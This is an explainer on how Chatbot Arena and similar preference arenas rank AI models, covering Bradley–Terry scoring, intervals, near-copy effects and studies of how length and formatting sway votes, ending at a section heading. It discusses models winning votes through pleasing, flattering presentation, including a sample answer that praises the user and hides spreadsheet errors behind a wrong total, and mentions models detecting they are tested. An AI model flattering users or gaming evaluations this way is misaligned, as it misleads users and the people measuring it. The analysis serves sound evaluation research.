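# Human-preference arenas: whether Chatbot Arena rankings reward pleasing answers over capability, and what that does to measured progress

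## What is a human-preference arena, and what is the worry about it?

A human-preference arena is a website where people put the same question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site uses the votes to rank the models. Most of the models are chatbots like ChatGPT, which write text in reply to whatever the user types (the prompt). The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in April 2023 and a company now runs under the name Arena. AI developers cite its rankings, and news sites report the changes week by week.

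A vote in an arena records which of two answers somebody preferred, and people prefer answers for many reasons, some of which have little to do with quality. The worry is that if voters lean towards answers that read well, a developer can climb the ranking by making a model more agreeable rather than more capable. Anyone who then uses the ranking to measure AI progress will draw the wrong conclusion.

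### One battle, step by step

Suppose a user has an order spreadsheet with a formula that looks up each product's price in a second table. In some rows the formula shows an error instead of a price, and the total fails too. She describes the problem on Chatbot Arena and asks for a fix. The site picks two models and shows her both answers without naming the models.

She now has four buttons. Two pick one answer or the other as the winner, and the other two read "tie" and "both are bad". If she can't decide yet, she can write a follow-up, which goes to the same two models. Once she votes, the site reveals which models wrote the answers and draws a new pair for her next prompt. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* describes this procedure as of November 2026. The operators call each comparison a battle.

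The site's designers asked voters to compare two answers rather than give marks out of ten because they could not hold a large and changing crowd to one grading standard. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Chatbot Arena*, the founding paper, that people need no shared standard to say which of two answers is better. But a vote for one answer shows only that the voter preferred it to the other, and both may be wrong. Voters can give an absolute judgment only by choosing the "both are bad" button.

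Users can pick models by name and chat with them, alone or side by side, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the official rankings. In the early data, Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its maker, because these could reveal which chatbot the user was judging.

Conversations in those early battles averaged 1.3 turns, and the average answer was 269 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly two hundred English words. So the typical voter read two answers of a few paragraphs each and judged them after a single exchange. Voters don't have to try the advice before they vote.

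### Where Chatbot Arena came from

In the spring of 2023 new chatbots were appearing every week, many of them free for anyone to download and modify. The Berkeley group had released one of its own, Vicuna. Researchers had no good way to tell which models were better. In its May 2023 launch post, the team behind Arena explained that people ask chatbots open-ended questions, and that it is very hard to write a program that grades the replies. The team borrowed a solution from chess, which rates players on the results of many one-on-one games. The site collected 4,700 valid votes in about its first week.

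Language models were already being tested, usually on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions with known answers, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU or the school arithmetic problems of GSM-8K. Chiang and colleagues granted that benchmarks are cheap and that anyone can repeat them. But the questions are rarely open-ended, so they miss much of what people do with a chatbot. Because the questions never change, they also tend to leak into the text on which developers train their models, and a model may then score well because it was trained on them. For many complex tasks, nobody can write down a definitive right answer.

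Chiang and colleagues sorted tests by whether the questions are fixed or fresh, and whether the grading relies on known answers or human preference. Chatbot Arena uses fresh questions to deal with leakage and human preference to deal with the missing answer key. The distinction matters to the dispute because human preference is the feature that lets taste affect the measurement. A test can use fresh questions without relying on human preference, as a weekly programming contest does by grading against known answers.

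When the operators announced a funding round in October 2026, they added another complaint about fixed tests, arguing that such tests stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported this in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

The site moved to its own web address in September 2024 and took the name LMArena, with "LM" short for "language model." In January 2026 it became Arena, explaining that the platform had outgrown the "LM." By then it also ranked systems that make images and video.

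By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes on Chatbot Arena. In June 2026 the chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. By October the company was citing tens of millions of visitors a month, according to IT之家. The 82 million votes may not all be for text, since an earlier count of 50 million, announced by LMArena, included votes on images, video, search and web design. The text ranking, which is the one people usually mean, rested on 9,241,799 votes over 427 models on November 22, 2026 (Arena, 2026). A sample that large reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for any leaning the voters share.

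### Correct, helpful, pleasing

A vote for an answer might reflect at least three qualities. The answer may be correct, meaning that its statements are true or its code works as intended. It may be helpful, meaning that it gets the user closer to her goal. Or it may be pleasing, meaning that it makes a good impression when read, perhaps because it is confident, neatly laid out or friendly. A good answer often has all three qualities, so the distinction is easy to overlook.

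The user with the broken order sheet shows how they can differ. She might receive any of three answers. The first accurately explains that the error means the formula found no match in the price table, but this doesn't help her fix it. The second tells her in two blunt lines that some product names have a stray space at the end, and that removing the spaces will make the prices appear. This is correct and it helps. The third compliments her on a well-organised sheet, sets out the problem under headings and supplies a new formula that shows a zero wherever the lookup fails. The errors disappear and a total appears at the bottom, but it is too low because the missing prices now count as zero.

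She will prefer the blunt answer if she pastes in each formula and checks the sum, but she may well prefer the last one if she only reads the answers before voting. Her vote counts the same whether or not she tests the formulas.

The operators have described what voters should judge in different ways. Arena's *How It Works* tells users to decide which answer "best fits your needs", which is close to helpfulness. On a 2024 conference poster for the founding paper, Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric", but the poster's sample battle shows a user rejecting a wrong interpretation in favour of a correct and well-organised one. A year later, LMArena wrote about breaking preference down into components like tone, helpfulness, formatting and emotional resonance. It did not mention correctness, though it did not present the list as complete. In practice,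 each voter decides what to judge, and LMArena has said that people vote differently and that this is fine.

### The same taste in training

Developers also use human preferences to train the chatbots, through a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer shows people pairs of answers, records which one they pick, and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which is higher when people would probably like the answer better. The chatbot then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards the kinds of answer that score well. The developer doesn't have to ask a person about every answer, but the reward model learns what people like only from the recorded picks. If the people who made those picks preferred confident answers,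 the chatbot will learn to sound confident.

An arena produces the same sort of data. Chiang and colleagues compared their early collection with a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic. The Anthropic dataset held 338,704 conversations from 143 people, while theirs held 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people. The two groups clearly differ, so a chatbot trained on one group's preferences may not please the other. But the connection between training data and arena votes can be much closer, because Arena shares some of its votes with developers. It tells users that it does this to help developers build better models "for people like you".

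A test is normally useful because it can catch what training got wrong. That becomes harder when the same preferences shape both training and the test. If raters missed a fault during training, voters are likely to miss it in a battle, and it may even win the model votes. LMArena's operators see this loop too, but they think it is good for developers to tune models to the preferences of millions of people. Whether they are right is an empirical question that depends on what those preferences track.

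### Two claims

Critics of arenas tend to treat two claims as one. The first is that arenas reward pleasing answers over capability. Capability here means how well a model does tasks whose results someone can check without asking whether a reader liked them, such as producing an order sheet that adds up. The weak form of the claim is that presentation has some effect on votes. This is hardly controversial, and the operators themselves work on statistical adjustments for style and sentiment. The strong form is that presentation affects votes so much that a less capable model can outrank a more capable one. Establishing that requires battles in which somebody knows independently which answer was right.

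The second claim is that arena scores therefore misstate progress. They would overstate it if new models gave more pleasing answers without being more capable, and understate it if models gained abilities that voters rarely use or cannot recognise.

The ranking of late November 2026 shows why the second possibility deserves attention. The top ten text models scored between 1,501 and 1,527 points. On the site's chess-style scale, a gap of that size means first place should beat tenth in only about 54 of 100 votes. According to Arena, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which entered the list that week, scored one point below the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model may be no better at what people ask of it there, or it may be better and voters do not see the difference. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings, cautions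 that they reflect users' subjective preferences and are not an absolute test of ability.

The two claims are worth assessing separately, because either could be true without the other. If voters favoured pleasing answers but every leading model were equally pleasing, the bias would cancel out and the ranking could still be right. Even if voters judged every answer perfectly, the scores could flatten because most prompts had become too easy to separate the best models.

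### The case for arenas

The operators have a serious answer to the critics, which LMArena set out most fully in June 2025. Users write their own prompts about things they actually want, and around 70% of each month's prompts are fresh. A developer cannot train a model on the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. LMArena also claimed that developers cannot prepare a model for the prompts it will face, however many variants they try. That claim is too strong. Fresh prompts stop a model from relying on memorised answers, but it can still use a warm tone or plenty of headings in response to any prompt.

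Voting is also blind, so voters cannot favour an answer because it came from a famous company. They are unpaid, so they have no quota to fill, and the site does not press them to vote when they are unsure. LMArena adds that the crowd includes subject-matter experts whom no labelling firm could hire, and that they judge answers to their own questions. This is an advantage over hired graders, because the person who asked a question knows what she wanted. Chiang and colleagues also reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

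The case for arenas is strongest for work that has no answer key. People ask chatbots to soften an email, plan a week of dinners or suggest a name for a boat. Such requests are a large part of what chatbots are for, and a field that measured only what a program can grade would leave them out. Here the preference of the person who asked is close to being the standard. If she wanted a warmer email and voted for the warmer one, she made no mistake, and the complaint that arenas reward pleasing answers is much weaker. The complaint remains strong for the order sheet, because it has a correct total that the voter may never work out.

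## How do votes become a score?

Chatbot Arena calculates scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It takes account of whom each chatbot beat. Ranking chatbots by the share of battles they win would be simpler but unfair, because they meet different opponents. One that mostly faced the weak chatbots of 2023 might win 80% of its battles, while a better one that met only the leaders might win half.

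### From strengths to odds

The Bradley–Terry model gives every competitor a single number, its strength, and assumes that the odds in any pairing equal the ratio of the two strengths. If model A has strength 3 and model B has strength 2, the odds are 3 to 2, and A should win 60 of every 100 votes. The formula does not account for the prompt, the subject or the person voting.

Ratios are awkward to put in a list, so rating systems use the logarithms of the strengths, which turn ratios into differences. Chatbot Arena also follows the chess convention of multiplying the base-10 logarithm by 400. The result is the arena score, and two short formulas connect it to votes:

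gap in points = 400 × log₁₀(odds of winning)

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, and B beats C in 70 of 100. The first result gives odds of 1.5 to 1, or a gap of about 70 points. The second gives odds of 2.33 to 1, or about 147 points. A and C have not been compared directly, but the Bradley–Terry model can still predict how often A would win. Adding the gaps is equivalent to multiplying the odds, and 1.5 times 2.33 gives odds of 3.5 to 1, so A should beat C 78% of the time.

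The same formula converts a gap on the leaderboard into an expected share of votes. A model with a 10-point lead should win only about 51 votes in 100 against the lower-rated model. A 100-point lead raises that to 64, and a 400-point lead raises it to 91.

The prediction for A and C could be wrong, since C might beat A by being good at exactly the things A is bad at. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because it places all models on a single scale.

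### Fitting the strengths

Real results rarely fit the predictions exactly. Say that A and C do meet, and A wins 70 of 100 battles instead of the predicted 78. No set of strengths now reproduces all three results, so the operators choose the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With those strengths, A is expected to beat B 57% of the time, B to beat C 67% and A to beat C 73%. The gap between A and B has shrunk from 70 points to 49 without any new votes between them, so a model's score can change because of battles it took no part in.

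The scores are calculated with a logistic regression, the standard statistical tool for yes-or-no outcomes. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Each battle becomes a row of numbers with a 1 for one model, a −1 for its opponent and a 0 for every other model, and the regression finds one coefficient per model. Style control adjusts the scores for length and formatting by adding more coefficients to the same regression.

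Votes determine only the differences between models' scores. Adding 500 points to every score would change no prediction, so the operators have to choose a reference point. Huang and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena set the score of an older open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and calculated the other scores relative to it.

LMArena has published the ranking code, so outsiders can check the method and run it on their own data. They can't recompute the whole leaderboard, because the site's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, commits it to releasing only a fraction of the votes.

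### Why Chatbot Arena dropped Elo

At launch the site used Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and many people still call arena scores "Elo". Elo uses the same formula for the odds but updates the ratings after every game. The winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. A setting called K controls how far one game can move a rating. The blogger realcwl gives Chatbot Arena's early value as 4. At that value, a model would gain 2 points for beating an equally rated opponent and about 2.6 for beating one rated 100 points higher.

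Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess players because they improve and decline. It suits chatbots badly because most models on the site did not change, so last month's votes were as informative as yesterday's. The order of the votes still affected the Elo ratings. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes a demonstration in which replaying the same battles in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

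The Berkeley team's first remedy was to shuffle the votes into 1,000 random orders and calculate the ratings for each. Chiang and colleagues explained in December 2023 that this gave stable scores but made the uncertainty look larger than it was. They added that chess needs a running update because players compete all over the world, whereas the arena had its complete voting history in one place. So they switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes at once and ignores their order. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) also note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that with enough votes, Bradley–Terry scores settle on the true strengths, if such strengths exist, while running Elo scores never do.

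The change made it more important that models stay the same over time, but a company can alter a hosted model without telling anyone. When Chiang and colleagues switched methods, they separated the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, whose votes they had previously pooled. The March version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, which means the March version would be expected to win about 57 of every 100 votes between the two. Users may have preferred the March version, but the team listed two other possible explanations. The crowd and its prompts might have changed over the summer, and the retired March version had never faced the newer models. The team put the March version back online, and after 1,000 new votes it was still performing well.

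### Ties and rejections

The Bradley–Terry model uses only wins and losses, but Chatbot Arena's voters can also choose "tie" or "both are bad". The operators count a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side, which brings the two scores closer together. If A gets 45 votes in 100 battles, B gets 25 and the other 30 are ties, splitting the ties gives A 60 wins to 40, a lead of 70 points. Dropping the ties gives A 45 wins to 25, a lead of 102 points. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, so anyone comparing scores from two arenas should check that both treat ties the same way.

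Ameli, Zhuang, Stoica and Mahoney object in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) that a tie is a separate outcome and should be modeled as one. In 1.8 million votes from 2023 and 2024, 35% of the votes between unrelated models were ties of one kind or the other.

Chatbot Arena's ranking code also counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie, which loses more information. This is the only vote that lets users judge the answers in absolute terms rather than against each other, and the score doesn't preserve that judgment. If the user with the broken order sheet gets two formulas that fail and rejects both, each model receives half a win, the same as if both formulas had worked and she had called a tie.

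### Which battles happen, and which votes count

Drawing pairs of models at random would waste votes on matchups with a known winner, such as a leading model against a weak one. In the founding paper, Chiang and colleagues favoured pairs where one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. They tested this method in a simulation using strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. It needed 4,400 votes to pin down the win rates of individual pairs, compared with 6,800 for random drawing. The reduction was much smaller for the overall scores, from 17,200 votes to 16,400.

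Arena now normally gives each public model an equal chance of selection, though it makes some adjustments. At least one model in every battle must be public, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

Battle counts are still uneven, because new models have had less time to collect votes and retired ones collect no more. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that the Bradley–Terry model was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, and warned that it could make a new model look stronger than it is. In their comparison, Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Arena partly addressed the problem in the same month, July 2025, by changing its regression to give a battle less weight the more often battles like it occur (*Leaderboard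 Changelog*). Without this weighting, if A and C had met 1,000 times in the example above and the other pairs 100 times each, the compromise would have been closer to the A–C result. Arena maintains that weighting makes its scores unbiased however it draws the pairs, but weighting cannot supply votes for pairs that never met. The 427 text models on the November 2026 list form about 91,000 possible pairs, and many of them could never have met because Arena retired one model before the other came out. Arena can compare those pairs only by adding up gaps through other models.

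The operators also discard some votes. Since July 2025 they have limited how many votes they keep on the most repeated prompts, which removes around 10% of the total. They also drop conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, less than 4% of the total. Since September 2025 they have filtered out people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues had tested an early version of such a filter on 25 users who typed gibberish or "hi" a hundred times, mixed with 25 normal users. At its stricter setting, the filter caught 13 of the 25 bad users and wrongly flagged one normal user.

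Arena can correct for a bias without deleting votes. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and in May it started counting the votes from them. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression. This works well for biases the operators know about and can measure.

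### Intervals and ranks

Another batch of voters would have produced slightly different scores, so each score has a confidence interval, a range that allows for this chance variation. Until July 2025 Chatbot Arena estimated its intervals with the bootstrap, which simulates new batches by drawing battles at random from the existing record, allowing repeats, and refitting the scores each time. The spread of the refitted scores shows how much they vary by chance. Arena then switched to a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. Chiang and colleagues had argued for formula-based intervals that stay valid even where the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately true.

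The width of a score's 95% interval depends mainly on the number of votes. A model with 1,000 decisive votes against opponents of similar and well-established strength has an interval of roughly ±22 points. The interval shrinks to about ±7 points with 10,000 votes and about ±2 with 100,000. A model that has just qualified for the leaderboard could rank almost anywhere in a top ten that spans 26 points.

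In November 2025 LMArena changed how it turns intervals into ranks. Every model now has a raw rank, which is its place in the order of scores, and a rank spread, which runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow. According to Arena, a model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval has a top above the bottom of its own.

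Model X might have an interval of 1,515 to 1,525, model Y 1,510 to 1,518, and model Z 1,501 to 1,509. X has the highest score, but its interval overlaps with Y's, so both have a rank spread of first to second and Arena treats them as tied. Z is third because its interval lies below the other two. News reports usually give the raw rank, so they would put X first.

The intervals treat votes as independent draws from one population, but Huang and colleagues point out that the same people, or similar people, vote many times. The intervals also do not account for any bias that voters share.

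### What a point measures

A 100-point gap between two arena scores means that the higher-scoring model wins about 64% of the votes against the other. The gap isn't a fixed amount of capability, because it depends on the arena's voters and prompts. The scale's zero point is also arbitrary, so a model with 1,500 points is not 25% better than one with 1,200.

The score gap between two models depends heavily on what users ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. On the arena's scale, those win rates would put the models about 585 points apart for the games and 23 for the films. The samples were small, and a language model, not human voters, judged the answers. But the example shows that the overall gap is an average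 over the prompts users send. If they asked for more film tips and fewer games, GPT-4's lead would shrink without either model changing.

The score also depends on who votes. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the early conversations were in English. They also acknowledged that they were measuring helpfulness but not safety.

### Near-copies break the predicted odds

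Adding up score gaps works only if voters compare every pair in the same way, and economists have had a counterexample since 1960. Suppose a shop sells a jazz record and two recordings of the same symphony, one slightly clearer than the other. Nearly everybody who compares the two symphony recordings will choose the clearer one, since nothing else separates them. The choice between symphony and jazz depends on taste, and a little extra clarity hardly affects it, so giving each record a single score cannot account for both facts.

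AI companies often release near-copies of their models, as new versions or as different sizes within one family. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Luce's choice axiom holds for them. The axiom says that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is available. For votes on pairs, it implies that odds multiply along a chain, as they did for A, B and C.

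Bakshi and colleagues analysed 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they labelled each pair of models as versions of the same model, different sizes from the same generation, other models from the same company, or unrelated. They then fitted a regression that multiplied the score gap by a separate factor for each kind of pair. If the Bradley–Terry model were right, every factor would be 1. The factor was 1.37 for versions, 1.26 for sizes and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A factor of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%.

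Meta's Llama 3 shows the effect in raw votes. The large version beat the small one in 64.7% of the 7,797 battles between them that had a winner, compared with the 60.3% implied by their results against the same other opponents. Related models also tied more often, so voters either saw no difference between them or had a clear favourite.

The finding seems solid, though the size of the effect depends on how ties are counted. Those factors come from decisive votes only, and they fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06 when Bakshi and colleagues split the ties, as Chatbot Arena does. A smaller set of 135,634 votes from 2025 showed an effect in the same direction, with wider margins of error. The cause is less certain. In the 2025 votes, the effect was strongest in pairs whose answers used similar wording. This fits the story of the two symphonies, but Bakshi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that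 explanation.

This hardly matters for the leaderboard as a whole. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for the effect changed the average model's score by 2.2 points and the most affected model's by 8. No two related models swapped places. It matters more to a developer who wants to know how clearly a new version beats the old one, because the scores make that contest look closer than it is. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between two related models estimated their win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many there were.

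### Two votes can change first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to delete to put a different model on top. They couldn't try every combination, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores to check the result. The method can miss sets of votes that would change the top model, but refitting confirms every change it reports.

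In a public set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two votes was enough to move one version of GPT-4 from second place to first, ahead of another version. In those two votes, the second-place version had lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The Bradley–Terry model assigns such a loss a very low probability, so a single one lowers the score much more than a loss to an equal would.

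This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two versions were nearly level to begin with and Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes. When they instead deleted 1% of the votes at random, about 570, the leader kept its place in 77 of 100 trials. The weakness also isn't limited to chatbots or internet crowds. Deleting 17 of 109,892 basketball games was enough to change the top team in the American professional league.

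Ranking models by their confidence intervals helps but doesn't remove the problem. Huang and colleagues found that deleting 29 votes still changed which models shared first place. The human votes on MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully written questions with expert graders, were far more robust, and changing the leader required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the experts and the questions. But MT-bench compared only six models, so fewer may have been close to the top.

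The result is a good reason to ignore a change in first place between models a few points apart, but not to doubt a lead of 100 points, which would take far more than a handful of odd votes to overturn.

### How many votes separate close models

Enough votes would settle even a close contest between two models, and *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many are needed. If δ is the distance between one model's true win rate against the other and 50%, an evaluator needs about 2.63/δ² decisive votes between them to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If one model wins 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the evaluator needs about 731 votes. Halving δ quadruples the number.

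Lee then looked at 34 pairs of Chatbot Arena models, a small sample limited to pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Most were easy to separate, and the median pair needed only 26 votes. But in six pairs the winner took no more than 60% of the votes, and the typical pair among these needed about 500. In an arena for computer code, where voters could run the programs before choosing, 41% of the pairs were this close.

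Lee warns that failing to find a difference between two models often means only that there were too few votes, not that the models are equally good. The formula covers only direct battles, though. A leaderboard also uses each model's results against other models, so it can separate two that have seldom met. Small gaps still require many votes. A lead of 10 points would take about 12,700 direct votes to establish. The one-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 in November 2026 would take about 1.3 million, and it would mean that one of them wins 50.1% of the time.

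## How far do length and formatting sway votes, and does adjusting for them help?

In the summer of 2024, Chatbot Arena's ranking did not match many people's opinions of the models. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then Anthropic's best, and ranked ten places above the older Claude 3 Opus. In *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*, the blogger Goedecke recalls that people widely considered the Claude Sonnet models the best available for most of that year, even though they did poorly on the arena. He thinks voters give too much weight to style, so long, chatty answers with emojis win votes they don't deserve.

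The operators suspected something similar. In August 2024 LMSYS, the organisation through which the Berkeley team then ran the site, published *Does style matter?*, which proposed a way to measure how much of a model's score came from the look of its answers. This method, called style control, has since become the usual defence against the charge that arenas reward presentation.

### Style control, step by step

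Style control adds four coefficients to the Bradley–Terry regression, for differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold passages and lists. Chatbots produce the last three with markdown, a simple markup that a website turns into formatting. The regression becomes:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is a style coefficient, the weight of that difference in the vote. The same votes determine the strengths and the style coefficients together.

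LMSYS measured the differences in relative terms:

z = (amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

The formula gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40, because 20 extra tokens matter much more in a short answer. LMSYS then rescaled each feature so that one unit was a standard deviation, which is roughly the typical difference between two answers.

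The length coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. These are natural logarithms of odds, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 28% better odds of winning. Between two equally strong models, the longer answer would win 56 votes in 100 instead of 50, as if its model had a 43-point lead. A one-standard-deviation difference in lists is equivalent to a lead of about 5 points.

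Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which is a 70-point lead, and A's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. Style control attributes about 43 of those points to length, leaving A with a 27-point lead. This predicts that A would win 54% of the votes if both models' answers had the same length and formatting.

The regression can separate a model's strength from its style only because the style of a model's answers varies from battle to battle. If model A wins more often when its answer is much longer than model B's, the regression attributes the extra wins to length, but if A wins at the same rate whatever the lengths, it attributes its wins to A's strength.

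### Which models moved

GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh when LMSYS applied all four adjustments. Grok-2 mini, a small model from xAI, fell from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. On a subset of harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first. OpenAI's main ChatGPT model led the overall list both before and after the adjustments. LMSYS also wrote that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but in its own table the model stayed sixth overall and gained one place on the hard prompts.

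The adjustment was bound to move models with long, formatted answers down and models with plainer answers up. Goedecke treats the result as a successful repair, and it looked like one to anyone who already believed that the arena had underrated Claude. The new ranking agrees with the critics' opinion of Claude, which mildly supports it but doesn't independently show which order was right.

LMSYS also adjusted for length alone and for markdown alone. With length left out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists then included part of the effect of length. Length had the largest coefficient, but adjusting for it alone moved GPT-4o mini only to eighth place, while adjusting for markdown alone moved it to eleventh. How far a model moves depends on how unusual its answers are as well as on how much voters respond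 to each feature.

For its first nine months, style control was an option that leaderboard readers could turn on. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, say it became the default view in May 2025. The change probably came late in the month. *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Tencent, reproduces the leaderboard as of 18 May, which still ordered models by unadjusted rank and listed the adjusted rank in a separate column. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* says a redesigned site launched on 27 May, so the operators may have switched then. Text scores copied from the site today are therefore normally adjusted for style.

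Arena has not adjusted every ranking for style. In August 2025 it returned its ranking of models that search the web to the ordinary Bradley–Terry score, because style had different effects there and the team wanted to study them first. Others have copied the method, including Scale AI, which sells training data and describes style control for its rival arena in the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

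The 2024 coefficients may not hold generally. LMArena found them fairly stable in its own votes from April to July 2025. But when Huang, Wang and colleagues fitted the same four features to two rounds of blind votes on chatbots that AI agents had trained, the split between features changed between rounds. The length coefficient rose from 0.169 to 0.394, while the one for bold text fell from 0.223 to about zero. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 usable votes, so some of this change is chance. The overall preference is clearer than the split, since the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round.

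### 137,293 French votes

By far the most detailed study of presentation is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which analyses 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations from Compar:IA. France's Ministry of Culture and the government's digital directorate run this arena, which opened to the public in October 2024 and works in nearly the same way as Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas works for the arena, and his co-authors are at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL.

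The team first reconstructed each answer as it stood at the time of the vote, because 11% of the conversations had continued afterwards. They counted bold passages, headings, list items, code blocks and emoji, and measured length, readability, sentence structure and vocabulary variety. They calculated vocabulary variety as the number of different words divided by the total number of words within a moving 50-word window, so that long answers wouldn't score badly just for repeating common words. They then added these measures to a Bradley–Terry regression, as LMSYS had done, and kept the 116 models with at least 100 battles.

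The table shows how much the odds of winning change when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival, after adjusting for which models wrote the answers.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
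| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These effects sound larger as odds than as shares of the vote. Two evenly matched answers have odds of 1 to 1. If one has a standard deviation more bold text, the 19% figure makes its odds 1.19 to 1, so it wins 1.19 / 2.19, or 54.3%, of the votes. The 11% figure gives 52.6%, and the 16.8% figure for vocabulary gives 53.9%. Most votes would have gone the same way without the bold text. Still, 19% better odds add 30 points on the arena's scale, more than the gap between first and tenth place on Chatbot Arena in November 2026. When scores are that close, a small advantage in every battle can move a model up several places.

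Every formatting figure shrinks as the regression includes more features, because the features tend to occur together. An answer with headings usually has bold text, lists and more words as well, so the figure for each feature depends on which others are included. The last column also uses slightly fewer battles, 127,092, but that doesn't explain the drop, since the formatting-only figure for bold on those same battles was 20.4%. Because of this overlap between features, Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading any one figure as the effect of adding bold text to an answer. They regard bold text and vocabulary variety as the two features most consistently correlated with winning.

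The vocabulary result is surprising, since voters are unlikely to be counting distinct words. It persisted in several checks, though it fell to 11.7% when the team left out common function words and to 13.3% when they left out capitalised words, a rough way to exclude names. But a varied vocabulary may be a sign of substance, because an answer may have used the specific terms its subject called for. Chatbot Arena's style control doesn't adjust for vocabulary variety, and doing so might remove some of what the ranking should measure.

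Length mattered far more when the answers were short. In battles with answers below the median length, an extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% better odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This difference is easier to explain if short answers often leave out something the user needs than if voters simply prefer longer answers.

Bold text was linked to better odds of winning in all 14 subject areas with enough votes to analyse, from 15% better in education to 64% better in politics and government. The link was less consistent across types of task. It was positive for advice, summaries and code, but for translation the estimate was negative and not clearly different from zero. A translation rarely needs emphasis that the original lacked. The team sorted the tasks with an untested list of keywords, so the results by task are only a rough guide.

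### Fewer votes for bold text in longer conversations

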